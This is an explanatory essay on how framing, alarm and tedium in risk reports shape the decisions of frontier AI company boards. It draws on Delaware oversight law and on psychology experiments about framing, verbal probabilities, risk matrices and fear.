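# How the communication of risk shapes board decisions on frontier AI

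## Boards, their duty of oversight and the meaning of calibration

A board of directors appoints and supervises a company's executives, approves its largest decisions and is legally responsible for overseeing it. The boards of companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, oversee some unusual risks, for instance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, or that people lose control of it. Few directors can assess such risks themselves, so they depend on what executives and staff tell them. The way those people describe a risk may therefore affect whether a board delays a model, pays for more safety work or does nothing. Evidence on how large that effect is, and on whether errors tend to overstate or understate the risk, is spread across psychology, law, accident investigation and the recent history of the AI companies.

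### What directors do and how they find things out

OpenAI, Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so that state's law largely determines what their boards must do. Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors; powers; number, qualifications, terms and quorum* requires a company's affairs to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. In a large company, executives do the managing under the board's direction. A board can delegate much of its work to committees of its members. Some AI developers have added other oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, which can halt model releases, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board.

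Most directors serve part-time. An outside director typically has other work, attends a handful of meetings a year and prepares by reading papers that management wrote. *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996), the Delaware ruling behind the modern duty of oversight, concerned a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches, more than any board could watch. Allen observed that employees deep inside a company make most of its decisions without the directors' attention, and that some of those decisions can seriously harm the company.

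The law protects this dependence. Under the same section of the Delaware Code, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. Without this protection, few people would probably serve on a board. But a director who accepts a mild summary of a worrying test result is usually protected too. This gives a good deal of power to whoever drafted the summary, who often works for the executives who want to release the product.

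In *AI in the Boardroom*, Bafus, Bell and Grasso suggest that AI tools could give boards more information relative to management and allow directors to oversee more independently. But a director who asks a chatbot to critique a board paper is still working from the paper that management supplied, and at an AI company the chatbot may also be the company's own product.

### The duty of oversight

*Algorithmic Oversight* (Matera, 2026) describes Delaware's oversight doctrine as built around information, and the doctrine's history supports this. In 1963 the state's Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to set up a "system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing. In 1994 stockholders sued the directors of Caremark, which eventually paid about $250 million over allegations that its employees had paid doctors for referring patients. Chancellor Allen, ruling in 1996,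 thought the claims against the directors were extremely weak and approved a modest settlement. But he did not read the 1963 case as allowing directors to remain uninformed. He wrote that they must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system that brings them timely and accurate information, and he left the level of detail to their business judgment.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this Caremark standard ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006). Directors can breach the duty by utterly failing to set up any reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it, and so missing problems that need their attention. In both cases a plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty, so a bad outcome is not enough to prove bad faith.

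Strine (2019) stated the rule plainly in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about listeria at an ice cream maker, writing that the board must "try". It must make a good faith effort to set up board-level reporting on the company's central compliance risks, and general discussion of operations does not count. According to *2024 Caremark Developments*, executives have a matching obligation to report warning signs up the chain of responsibility, usually known as escalation.

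In law, a "red flag" is narrower than an ordinary warning sign. The Delaware courts ruled in August 2026, in a suit against Boeing's directors, that a red flag must show so clear a need to act that ignoring it implies conscious disregard of duty. Directors must also have actually seen it. Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, read the ruling as a retreat from some recent decisions more favorable to plaintiffs. Even before the ruling, Caremark claims rarely reached trial. Yehonatan Shiman, writing on Columbia Law School's blog in September 2026, noted that the first trial of a Caremark claim involving a public company's director was, as far as he could tell, in July 2025.

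The Boeing ruling also relies on a distinction, important for AI, between the risk of breaking the law and business risk, the ordinary hazard of a lawful plan going wrong. Delaware judges defer to the board on business risk, and the ruling cites an earlier opinion noting that no Delaware case had ever imposed oversight liability for failing to monitor business risk alone. It is unclear which kind of risk a dangerous AI model poses. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, reported in May that no Delaware court had yet decided a Caremark claim about AI risk of any sort.

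Legislatures have turned part of the risk into legal risk. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states, California, New York and Illinois, with frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A board that ignored its company's breaches of those laws would be exposed to a familiar kind of Caremark claim. Lawfully releasing a dangerous model is a different case. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, pointed out in mid-November that no rule in force set a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. The next day the office of the Governor of California, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), announced next steps towards mandatory standards.

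The Caremark standard requires little of the reports themselves, which matters for the communication of risk. Strine said explicitly that the court was examining whether the board had made an effort to have a reporting system, not how effective that system had been. Allen conceded that directors may sometimes be misled under any system. A board with a committee, a schedule and a thick file of reports could therefore meet the standard in full even if every member was mistaken about the danger.

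### Catastrophic and speculative risks

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, vast economic damage or permanent loss of human control. For example, a model could talk an untrained person through making and spreading a dangerous virus. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), also known as SB 53, sets a lower threshold. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the routes to such harm that the law covers: a model gives expert-level help with weapons, commits crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human involvement, or evades its developer's control.

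A speculative risk is one with no past cases from which to estimate its frequency. One example is the risk that a model copies itself out of its developer's computers and keeps running permanently where nobody can shut it down. That risk might also be catastrophic. "Catastrophic" describes the size of the harm, while "speculative" describes the evidence and does not mean "unlikely". Lawyers could disagree about whether a speculative risk is also "foreseeable" in the statute's sense.

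A bank that has made 200,000 car loans knows how many borrowers defaulted last year and how many did in the last recession. Its risk officer can give the board an expected loss rate, and the board can check it twelve months later. Even with such data, banks have misjudged their losses badly, as in 2008. The board of a frontier AI company has few or no past cases to consult, and the specialists it might call on disagree, sometimes about whether a danger exists at all.

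The harm also falls on different people. Bad loans first reduce the bank's own capital, while the victims of an engineered virus would mostly be strangers to the company that built the model. Directors' ordinary duty fits this case poorly because they owe it to the corporation and its stockholders, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. Three people died in the listeria outbreak, yet a stockholder brought the resulting suit on the company's behalf. The Caremark standard covers harm to outsiders only insofar as it also threatens the company or involves a breach of law.

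### Calibrated forecasts and calibrated communication

Calibration usually means a property of forecasts. When a forecaster gives each of 100 separate events a 10% chance, about 10 should happen if she is well calibrated. Luck alone could easily make it 6 or 14, but if 30 happen, she has been understating the danger. A single event is evidence of almost nothing, since things with a 10% chance do happen. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who announces a 10% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella. Methods of scoring forecasts therefore also reward distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

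Calibrated communication is reporting that leaves its audience as concerned, and as certain, as the evidence warrants. Whether a report meets this standard depends on what its audience believes afterwards, so nobody can tell by reading the report alone.

Suppose a safety team estimates a 5% chance that a safeguard will fail within a year, but could defend any figure from 1% to 20%. It writes "low risk" in the board paper. One director takes this to mean one in a thousand, and another takes it to mean one in ten. The team's estimate may be excellent, but the communication has failed, at least with the first director, whose figure is outside the team's range. A team can also convey a bad estimate perfectly. If the paper said "5%" instead, a third director might take the figure for a settled measurement, like a loan default rate. She would have the right level of concern but far too much certainty,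 and might see no reason to pay for another test.

Calibration still has meaning when experts disagree about how much concern the evidence warrants. A board that comes away believing they agree has been misinformed, whichever camp proves right. But their disagreement limits how precisely anyone can judge a report about a speculative risk.

A report can be accurate and still mislead. In the ice cream case, the complaint cited minutes from September 2014 in which an executive told the board that a recent sanitation audit "went well". It also alleged that the company had ten positive listeria tests that year and that the board heard about none of them. The court had to accept these allegations as true at that stage. Even if they were accurate, the executive may have said nothing false, but a director who hears about one good audit will assume that nothing worse was worth mentioning. Passing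 on the bad news may not be enough either. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* describes a case in which regulators' warnings did reach the board, but the court still thought it fair to infer from the complaint that the directors were not fully informed of what the warnings meant.

### One board paper, written three ways

An invented example shows three ways this can go wrong. An AI developer plans to release a model in March. Its safety team asks 40 volunteers without laboratory training to plan how to grow a dangerous pathogen. It picks 20 at random to use the model with its safeguards off, and gives the other 20 only a search engine. Expert graders find 6 workable plans in the first group and 2 in the second. The team then switches the safeguards on and sends the model 1,000 harmful requests, and the model refuses 970 of them. Two of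 three outside biologists consider the results a sign of real danger. The third thinks a lack of laboratory skill, which the test did not measure, would stop nearly everyone. The board must choose between releasing in March and waiting six weeks for better safeguards.

Here is the first version of the paper.

> Safeguards performed strongly, refusing 97% of harmful requests. Even with safeguards off, 14 of 20 untrained users failed to produce a workable plan. An outside biologist considers laboratory skill the main barrier to misuse. Management recommends release in March.

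This is framing, the choice among equivalent or selective descriptions of the same facts. "Refusing 97%" is equivalent to "letting through 30 requests in 1,000", and an alert director can do the subtraction. The omissions are worse, because she could not learn about the search engine group or the other two biologists from anything on the page.

> With this model, three times as many untrained people worked out how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Thirty harmful requests got past our safeguards in a single test. If we release in March, the next mass-casualty attack could begin with our product.

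The second version is alarm, communication that raises fear or urgency whether or not the evidence warrants it. "Three times" is correct, but it rests on 6 people against 2. If the model had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about 24% of the time. The writer may still be right to worry. Two of the three biologists were worried too, and a board with real grounds for fear ought to feel some. But a director can't tell from this text how much of the fear comes from the evidence and how much from the wording.

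The third version takes up one row of a table on page 61 of a 90-page pack, between data centre insurance and staff training.

> Biosecurity, novice uplift: 30% v. 10% (20 per group). Refusal rate 97.0%. External review: mixed. Status: amber, unchanged. Mitigation ongoing.

This account is an example of tedium, which is length, repetition or routine that causes readers to miss what matters. It is the fullest of the three accounts and the only one that includes the comparison group, the size of the groups and the division among the biologists. But nothing in it marks this row as the one the March decision depends on, and a director who saw "amber" last quarter has little reason to stop at "amber, unchanged".

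In half a page near the front, a better paper would put the 6 and the 2 side by side, give the size of the groups, report both opinions among the biologists and the 30 requests that got through, and set out the choice. To find out whether directors came away with the right beliefs, one would have to ask them.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Researchers have run many experiments on how wording, fear and overload affect judgment, but the subjects are rarely sitting directors. Random assignment lets these experiments separate cause from coincidence. However, participants usually read a short text alone, with little at stake, and answer once, while directors argue in a group, can send a board paper back with questions, and deal with the same executives for years. Directors' experience might protect them from a slanted paper, or it might make them more confident in a wrong reading.

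Evidence about real boards is often incomplete or one-sided. Interviews and surveys record only what directors remember and are willing to admit. Inquiries and lawsuits can obtain minutes and emails, but most begin after something has gone wrong, so they rarely cover boards that received equally poor papers and avoided trouble by luck. Many Delaware rulings also come before trial, when the court is working from one side's allegations. Company filings and published safety reports show what a developer told investors or the public, which may differ from what its directors heard. AI companies offer only a handful of episodes to study, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from parties to the disputes.

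## Experiments on wording, framing and numbers

### The disease problem

Most research on framing goes back to a classroom questionnaire reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia chose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In one version, Program A would save 200 people for certain, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 students who read this version, 72% chose A.

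Another 155 students read about the same programs with the outcomes described as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Program D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time only 22% chose the certain option, Program C, even though it is the same as Program A. Saving 200 of 600 people leaves 400 dead. A sensible person could prefer either the certainty or the gamble, but it is much harder to defend a preference that depends on whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths.

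Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people weigh risky choices. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, and each further life or dollar affects them less than the one before. If the starting point is 600 deaths, saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 seems worth less than saving 200 for certain. If the starting point is no deaths, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths seems better than 400 for certain. People therefore tend to avoid risk when they see the outcomes as gains and to accept it when they see them as losses.

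On this theory, directors would be more inclined to release a model and accept the risk if the board paper described a six-week delay as a certain loss of revenue. They would be more inclined to delay if the paper treated the delay as the baseline and described early release as a way to gain extra revenue at some risk.

In another of their problems, 150 people made two choices at once. Most took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and most took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. The 73% who made both of these choices ended up with a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected combine to give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When the researchers showed the combined odds to a different group of 86 people, all of them chose the better pair.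 A board that approves a release under one agenda item and a smaller testing budget under another could make a similar mistake if nobody has worked out the combined effect.

Descriptions of safeguards can mislead in a related way. Tversky and Kahneman cite an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein about an imaginary vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine better when told it gave full protection against one of two equally common strains than when told it worked in half of cases. A safety team could likewise describe the same new filter as "completely blocking" one of two equally common methods of attack, or as letting half of attacks through.

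### How large the effect is

The framing effect is real, but the 1981 experiment made it look larger than it usually is. BITSS's *A replication example* describes the Many Labs project, in which 36 laboratories in 11 countries repeated 13 well-known experiments, including one on gain and loss framing. The framing effect replicated at between 53% and 67% of its original size. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, cites an effect of about the same size in a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. He also cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies of similar problems, in which 63% of people chose the certain option when it was framed as a gain and 41% when it was framed as a loss, a gap of 22 percentage points compared with 50 in the 1981 experiment.

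A 22-point gap means that the wording changed the answers of at least a fifth of the people. It may have changed more, because people who moved in the unexpected direction cancel out people who moved in the expected one. If the figure carried over to a board of nine, the wording would change the answers of about two directors. Having seen the problem before doesn't seem to reduce the effect. In *Online panels in social science research*, about a quarter of the workers on the crowd-work site MTurk said they had seen it, and the effect was no smaller among people who had.

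One recent replication, *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025), failed to find a clear framing effect. In the autumn of 2020, 1,000 Americans answered a version about Covid-19, when the choice was close to one their own governors faced. The gap between the two frames was about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the 11 other results from 2020 that Gaines compares with his own showed an effect at least as large as Many Labs found, and he does not conclude that people resist framing when the subject is serious. In his sample, people who knew someone who had died of Covid showed a gap of about 20 points, against 6 for the rest, though that group was too small to support a firm conclusion.

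Gaines had also changed the wording slightly, to saving "200 of those 600 people", which makes the other 400 easier to notice. Some critics think the whole framing effect comes from not mentioning the 400. "200 people will be saved" could mean *at least* 200, which would give readers who take it that way a good reason to choose the certain option. In *Exactly*, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) tested this by adding the word "exactly", and they still found the framing effect.

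DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested a more thorough remedy. He gave 1,697 American adults four choices each, about a disease, a drought, a wildfire and an investment. With the usual wording, participants chose the gamble 23.8% of the time in the gain version and 47.5% in the loss version. When DeKay spelled out both halves of every option, so that readers of the gain version learned how many people would be saved and how many would not, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. Complete descriptions therefore removed more than half of the effect and left about 10 percentage points. Earlier studies had found that this removes the effect altogether, but they were mostly smaller than DeKay's comparison, which had 477 people, so his estimate is probably better. On this evidence, a board paper that reports both the 970 requests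 a model refused and the 30 it answered would be much less prone to framing effects than one that reports only the 970, but the choice of words would still matter a little.

### Other kinds of framing

In the disease problem people choose between a certainty and a gamble, but many sentences in a board paper describe a single thing by its good or bad side, as when a butcher labels beef "80% lean" or "20% fat". Kühberger thinks this kind of framing probably works too, though he knows of only one meta-analysis, which covered 25 studies of food. In those studies, the positive description had a strong effect on people's attitudes but almost none on their stated intentions. So "97% refused" may make directors feel better about a safeguard without changing how they vote.

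Stressing what people stand to lose if they fail to act has the weakest evidence of these techniques, although communications advisers might recommend it first. Kühberger reports that such messages have very small effects and that meta-analyses disagree about whether gains or losses persuade better. Rewriting a safety proposal in terms of losses is therefore unlikely to win over a board by itself.

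The choice of label can also affect preferences. In a randomized survey from May 2026, *Effects of Patient Portal Message Framing on Treatment Preferences and Expectations*, American adults read one of three descriptions of the same knee scan, which used neutral language, the word "degenerative" or the word "damage". Those who read "damage" were more likely to want invasive treatment. Staff at an AI company make a similar choice when they call something an anomaly or an incident.

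Relative numbers can also have a large effect on choices. *Applying strategies from libertarian paternalism to decision making for prostate specific antigen* cites an experiment in which patients chose between two equally effective drugs. The drug whose benefit was given in relative terms was picked by 57%, and the one whose benefit was given in absolute terms by 15%. Relative numbers can have a similar effect when they describe a danger. "This model raises an amateur's chance of success by half" sounds grave, but it is true whether the chance goes from 20% to 30% or from two in a million to three in a million.

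Most slanted board papers probably leave facts out, which is cruder than rewording them. Kühberger calls this emphasis framing and separates it from framing that uses equivalent descriptions, because a reader who reacts differently to descriptions that aren't equivalent isn't making a mistake. The experiments on equivalent wording therefore provide little evidence of how far a determined author could move a board by choosing what to include.

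A director may also have a sensible reason to react to wording. People who hear that a glass is half full learn something about what the speaker thinks of it, and Kühberger argues that framing effects partly reflect this useful habit of inferring speakers' views from their wording. When management writes that safeguards "performed strongly", the director learns that management is satisfied. That is useful information if the managers are neutral, but less so if they want to release the model in March, because the wording then mostly reflects what they want.

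### One risk in several forms

Suppose a safety team thinks there is a 1% chance each year that a safeguard will fail badly. It could write any of the following:

- There is a 1% chance of a serious failure this year.
- Of 100 companies in our position, we would expect one to have a serious failure this year.
- We are 99% confident of getting through the year without a serious failure.
- There is a 9.6% chance of at least one serious failure in the next ten years.

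The last figure comes from raising the chance of getting through one year without a failure, 0.99, to the tenth power. This gives about 0.904, so the chance of at least one failure in ten years is 9.6%. (Adding 1% ten times gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts decades with two failures twice.) Over a director's three-year term, the same calculation gives 3.0%. An improvement can also be described in several ways. If a new safeguard lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, it has halved the risk, cut it by half a percentage point, or reduced the ten-year risk from 9.6% to 4.9%.

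The first three statements are equivalent. The ten-year statement adds the assumption that the years are independent, so that a first year without an incident is no evidence about the second. This may be false. If the 1% mainly reflects doubt about whether the safeguard contains a hidden flaw that attackers would find within months, then a company that gets through the first year is probably safe, and the ten-year risk is not much above 1%. If models grow more capable every year and attackers get better at using them, then 1% is right for this year but too low for later ones. A ten-year figure gives the board a better sense of the risk it is accepting, but only if the team also explains in the paper why it thinks one year resembles the next.

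### Words in place of numbers

A team that doesn't want to commit to a number can write "unlikely" instead. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has tried to give such words fixed meanings. In its guide, "likely" means a probability above 66%, "very likely" above 90% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested whether readers understand the panel's probability words as its guide defines them. They asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences from the panel's reports and say what probability the authors had in mind. The answers did not match the guide, even among volunteers who had it in front of them, and they varied with people's own beliefs about climate change. The match improved when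 the researchers put the numbers next to the words in the sentences.

Budescu and colleagues published a much larger version in 2014, with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers again took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Adding numbers helped again, narrowing the disagreement but not ending it. The pattern was similar across the languages.

A glossary at the front of a board pack is therefore not much use for any verbal probability, including the "very low" and "low" in Anthropic's published Risk Reports. Because readers' estimates are pulled toward 50%, those told that a disaster is "very unlikely" may on average imagine a higher probability than the author meant, so mild wording does not always reassure them. But individual directors may each have a different number in mind, and they can agree unanimously that a "low" risk is acceptable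 without discovering that they disagree about how likely it is.

Executives sometimes worry that giving a range, such as "5%, but it could be anywhere from 1% to 20%", will make them look incompetent. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments on how such statements affect trust, with 5,780 people in total, including one experiment on the BBC News website. People who saw a numerical range noticed that the figure was uncertain, but their trust in the number and its source barely fell. Verbal warnings that the true figure might be somewhat higher or lower reduced trust more, though still only slightly.

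This is encouraging for anyone who writes board papers, but the experiments dealt with facts such as unemployment and migration, for which official statisticians have good data. Published probabilities of AI catastrophe vary far more widely than unemployment figures. A director who reads "between 0.1% and 20%" might reasonably trust the team's honesty but have little confidence in its estimate.

### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

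A company with forty risks to report often puts them on a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each risk goes into one cell, whose color shows how urgent the risk is. In the invented matrix below, each cell's score is its likelihood band number multiplied by its severity band number.

| Chance per year | 1. Minor (under $10 million) | 2. Major ($10 million to $500 million) | 3. Severe (over $500 million) |
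|---|---|---|---|
| 3. High (over 25%) | 3, amber | 6, red | 9, red |
| 2. Medium (5% to 25%) | 2, green | 4, amber | 6, red |
| 1. Low (under 5%) | 1, green | 2, green | 3, amber |

A company might face a 6% chance of a contract dispute that would cost $12 million and a 4% chance of a data breach that would cost $400 million. The dispute has medium likelihood and major impact, so it scores 4 and is rated amber. The breach has low likelihood and major impact, so it scores 2 and is rated green. Yet the expected loss is $720,000 for the dispute and $16 million for the breach, about 22 times as much. The matrix ranks the dispute higher because $12 million and $400 million fall in the same impact band, while 4% and 6% fall in different likelihood bands.

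The matrix handles catastrophic risks worse, because its top severity band has no upper limit. A 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster has an expected loss of $1 billion a year and scores 3, which is amber. A 30% chance of an $11 million fine has an expected loss of $3.3 million and scores 6, which is red. The disaster would stay amber however large it became, as long as its likelihood was under 5%. The company could make the whole severe column red, and many boards would want that, but they could then no longer use the matrix to distinguish a one-in-thirty chance of disaster from a one-in-a-million chance.

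Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such reversals are a general problem with risk matrices, not just a result of badly chosen bands. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats his example of an American military standard that ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order.

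Risk matrices do worst when likely events are mild and severe ones are rare. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that a company could then do better by ranking its risks at random, and that this combination is quite common. Suppose a two-by-two grid scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and counts anything above 0.5 as high, and that each hazard's two scores add up to 0.75. A hazard with likelihood 0.40 and severity 0.35 is low on both, so it gets the lowest rating, and its true size is 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14. A hazard with likelihood 0.65 and severity 0.10 is high on one, so it gets a medium rating, but its true size is only 0.065. Every hazard with the lowest rating in this group is larger than every hazard with a medium one, so a board that started with the highest ratings would deal with all the smaller hazards first.

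Matrices are still popular. According to the Journal of Petroleum Technology, the Norwegian oil industry's standards recommend them for most of their illustrations of risk analysis. The consultant Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices have many limitations but defends them as a way to get people in a workshop talking, and thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. That is a fair defense of their use in workshops, but a board usually receives the finished matrix without the discussion. Many organizations use matrices to decide which risks their directors should focus on, yet Cox also noted that little rigorous research had tested whether matrices lead to better decisions.

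### Do professionals resist?

Directors might object that students and online volunteers are easily fooled, while directors are experienced and have a lot at stake. Researchers have tested most parts of this objection on other professionals.

Expertise seems to offer limited protection against framing. McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982) asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living than when they gave the chance of dying. In *Choice in politics*, Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken (2015) gave economic policy problems to students and professionals and found that highly qualified people were about as susceptible to framing as less qualified people, though they mention an older meta-analysis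 suggesting that experts may be somewhat less susceptible than students. According to Kühberger, numeracy has made little difference in framing studies. Specific training might help more. In *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*, lessons in probability and sampling brought modest to significant reductions in several kinds of framing effect among Argentine students and residents. The effect of describing a single quality by its good or bad side, as in "97% refused", was among the hardest to correct.

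Politicians, who are used to answering for their decisions, are also susceptible to framing. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) tested incumbents in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found them at least as prone as ordinary citizens to several common decision-making errors, including a strong framing effect. Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren't Better Decision Makers* reports figures from the same group's work with 154 members of parliament. Among the Canadians, 79% chose the gamble in the loss version of the disease problem and 34% in the gain version. The gap was 42 points among the Belgians and 15 among the Israelis. A comparison group of 515 Canadian citizens was, if anything, less affected by the framing.

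Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, found that 440 American local politicians were susceptible to framing. When the researchers stressed that the decision was public and could have consequences at the polls, politicians who wanted to be re-elected took more risks. Directors answer to courts and stockholders rather than voters, so accountability could well push them in a different direction. In an experiment that did not test framing, Rose, in *Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility*, found that experienced corporate directors sometimes preferred the legally defensible choice to the one their own ethics favored. A director thinking this way might value the sentence "management assesses the risk as low" because it protects her, whatever probability she thinks it stands for.

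Real stakes do not reliably remove framing effects. Tversky and Kahneman got a similar pattern in the paired-choice problem when they paid people according to their answers, and Kuehnhanss and colleagues cite a study that found that the choice between equivalent wordings affected votes in a Swiss referendum. Still, a single vote matters much more on a board than in a referendum, where voters have almost no influence on the result and therefore little reason to study the question.

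The professionals most like directors are probably those in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025). The 1,337 participants in its four experiments were Norwegian financial advisors, managers in a municipality and a hospital, and a mixed group of employees and leaders. The managers' scenario was about layoffs, a decision some of them might actually have faced during the pandemic. Everyone answered both the gain and the loss version, and half decided on behalf of a client or colleague, much as a board decides for others.

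In all four experiments people favored the gamble more in the loss version, but only by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a nine-point scale. Deciding for someone else made no consistent difference. A second statistical test compared how well the data fit an effect and no effect, and no effect fit slightly better in three of the four experiments. But that test assumed in advance that any effect would be of medium size, which counts against small ones, and four results in the same direction are unlikely to be chance. Framing therefore does seem to sway managers who have seen both versions, but only slightly. The gap was large among Canadian politicians, who saw one version each, which suggests that seeing both versions may reduce the effect of framing more than experience does, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

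The evidence on senior business people is thin. Corporate Visions' *Emotions Make Significant Difference in Executive Decision-Making, New Study Finds* reports that 113 executives were more willing to take risks when the choice was about losses. The company has a commercial interest in showing that the right sales message can sway executives, so this finding deserves little weight. The business school IMD holds that boards are more likely to pursue an opportunity when they discuss it as a matter of strategy, and more likely to look at the downsides when the discussion highlights the risks. This is plausible, but it is an observation, not an experimental result.

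Boards also talk before they decide, which almost none of these subjects could do. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, in *Biased Policy Professionals*, found framing effects among staff of the World Bank and Britain's aid ministry. They then let some of the professionals discuss the problems with each other, and concluded that discussion may reduce some of the biases. Discussion could help a board with equivalent frames, because only one director needs to point out that 97% refused means 30 dangerous answers per thousand requests. But if the board paper leaves out the comparison group, all the directors lack the same fact, and they could discuss the paper at length without finding it unless one of them thinks to ask.

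## Experiments and field studies on fear and false alarms

### Dread, unfamiliarity and perceived risk

The framing experiments mostly used dry sentences about numbers. A board paper on frontier AI may also describe an engineered virus or a model that escapes human control, and people judge frightening hazards by more than the number of deaths they expect. In the 1970s and 1980s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new and how controllable they were. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) described two sets of qualities that tended to go together. Hazards high on "dread" seem uncontrollable, deadly and potentially catastrophic, and often harm people who get none of the benefit. Hazards high on unfamiliarity are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to show their effects.

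Nuclear power scored high on both dread and unknown risk, and laypeople thought it far riskier than experts did. Dread had the stronger influence. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed expected annual deaths more closely.

A catastrophe caused by AI has nearly every quality in both clusters, so one would expect people to rate it as very risky. Recent surveys do not test this directly. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) and *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) build on Slovic's approach, but they focus on how people trade off AI's risks and benefits and don't place AI on the scales of dread and unfamiliarity. Ratings may also depend on which AI people have in mind. A director who uses a chatbot every day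 to draft emails may not find it frightening, even if the same model can help with virology.

According to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, studies of many technologies have found that the more useful people consider a technology, the less risky they tend to consider it. In frontier AI, usefulness and risk often rise together, because the skill in biology that makes a model valuable to a drug company could also make it valuable to a terrorist. A director who has just heard an impressive sales forecast may therefore judge the model safer, when the forecast is, if anything, a reason to judge it more dangerous.

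### When likelihood stops counting

Fear can also reduce the weight people give to probability. The law professor Cass Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, takes his clearest evidence from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001). They asked people how much they would pay to avoid an experiment with either a 1% or a 99% chance of a bad outcome. When the outcome was losing $20, the median answer was $1 at the lower chance and $18 at the higher one. When it was a painful but harmless electric shock, the median rose only from $7 to $10.

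Fear may not fully explain the result. People can easily multiply $20 by 1%, but a shock has no price to multiply, so they may have guessed. Sunstein's own experiment avoids this problem by having everyone price the same thing. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read only that the risk was of cancer, and others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". The table gives the mean payment in each group, with the median in brackets.

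| Risk of cancer | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 ($25) | $133 ($100) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 ($100) | $241 ($100) |

With the plain description, a tenfold increase in risk raised the median fourfold. With the gruesome description, the median did not change, but the mean rose by about 80%, so some students were still paying attention to the odds. Each group had only about 20 students, so the exact figures are unreliable. Sunstein and Zeckhauser later reported in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011) that people demanded the same price to accept a 1% chance of a shock as to accept a certain one.

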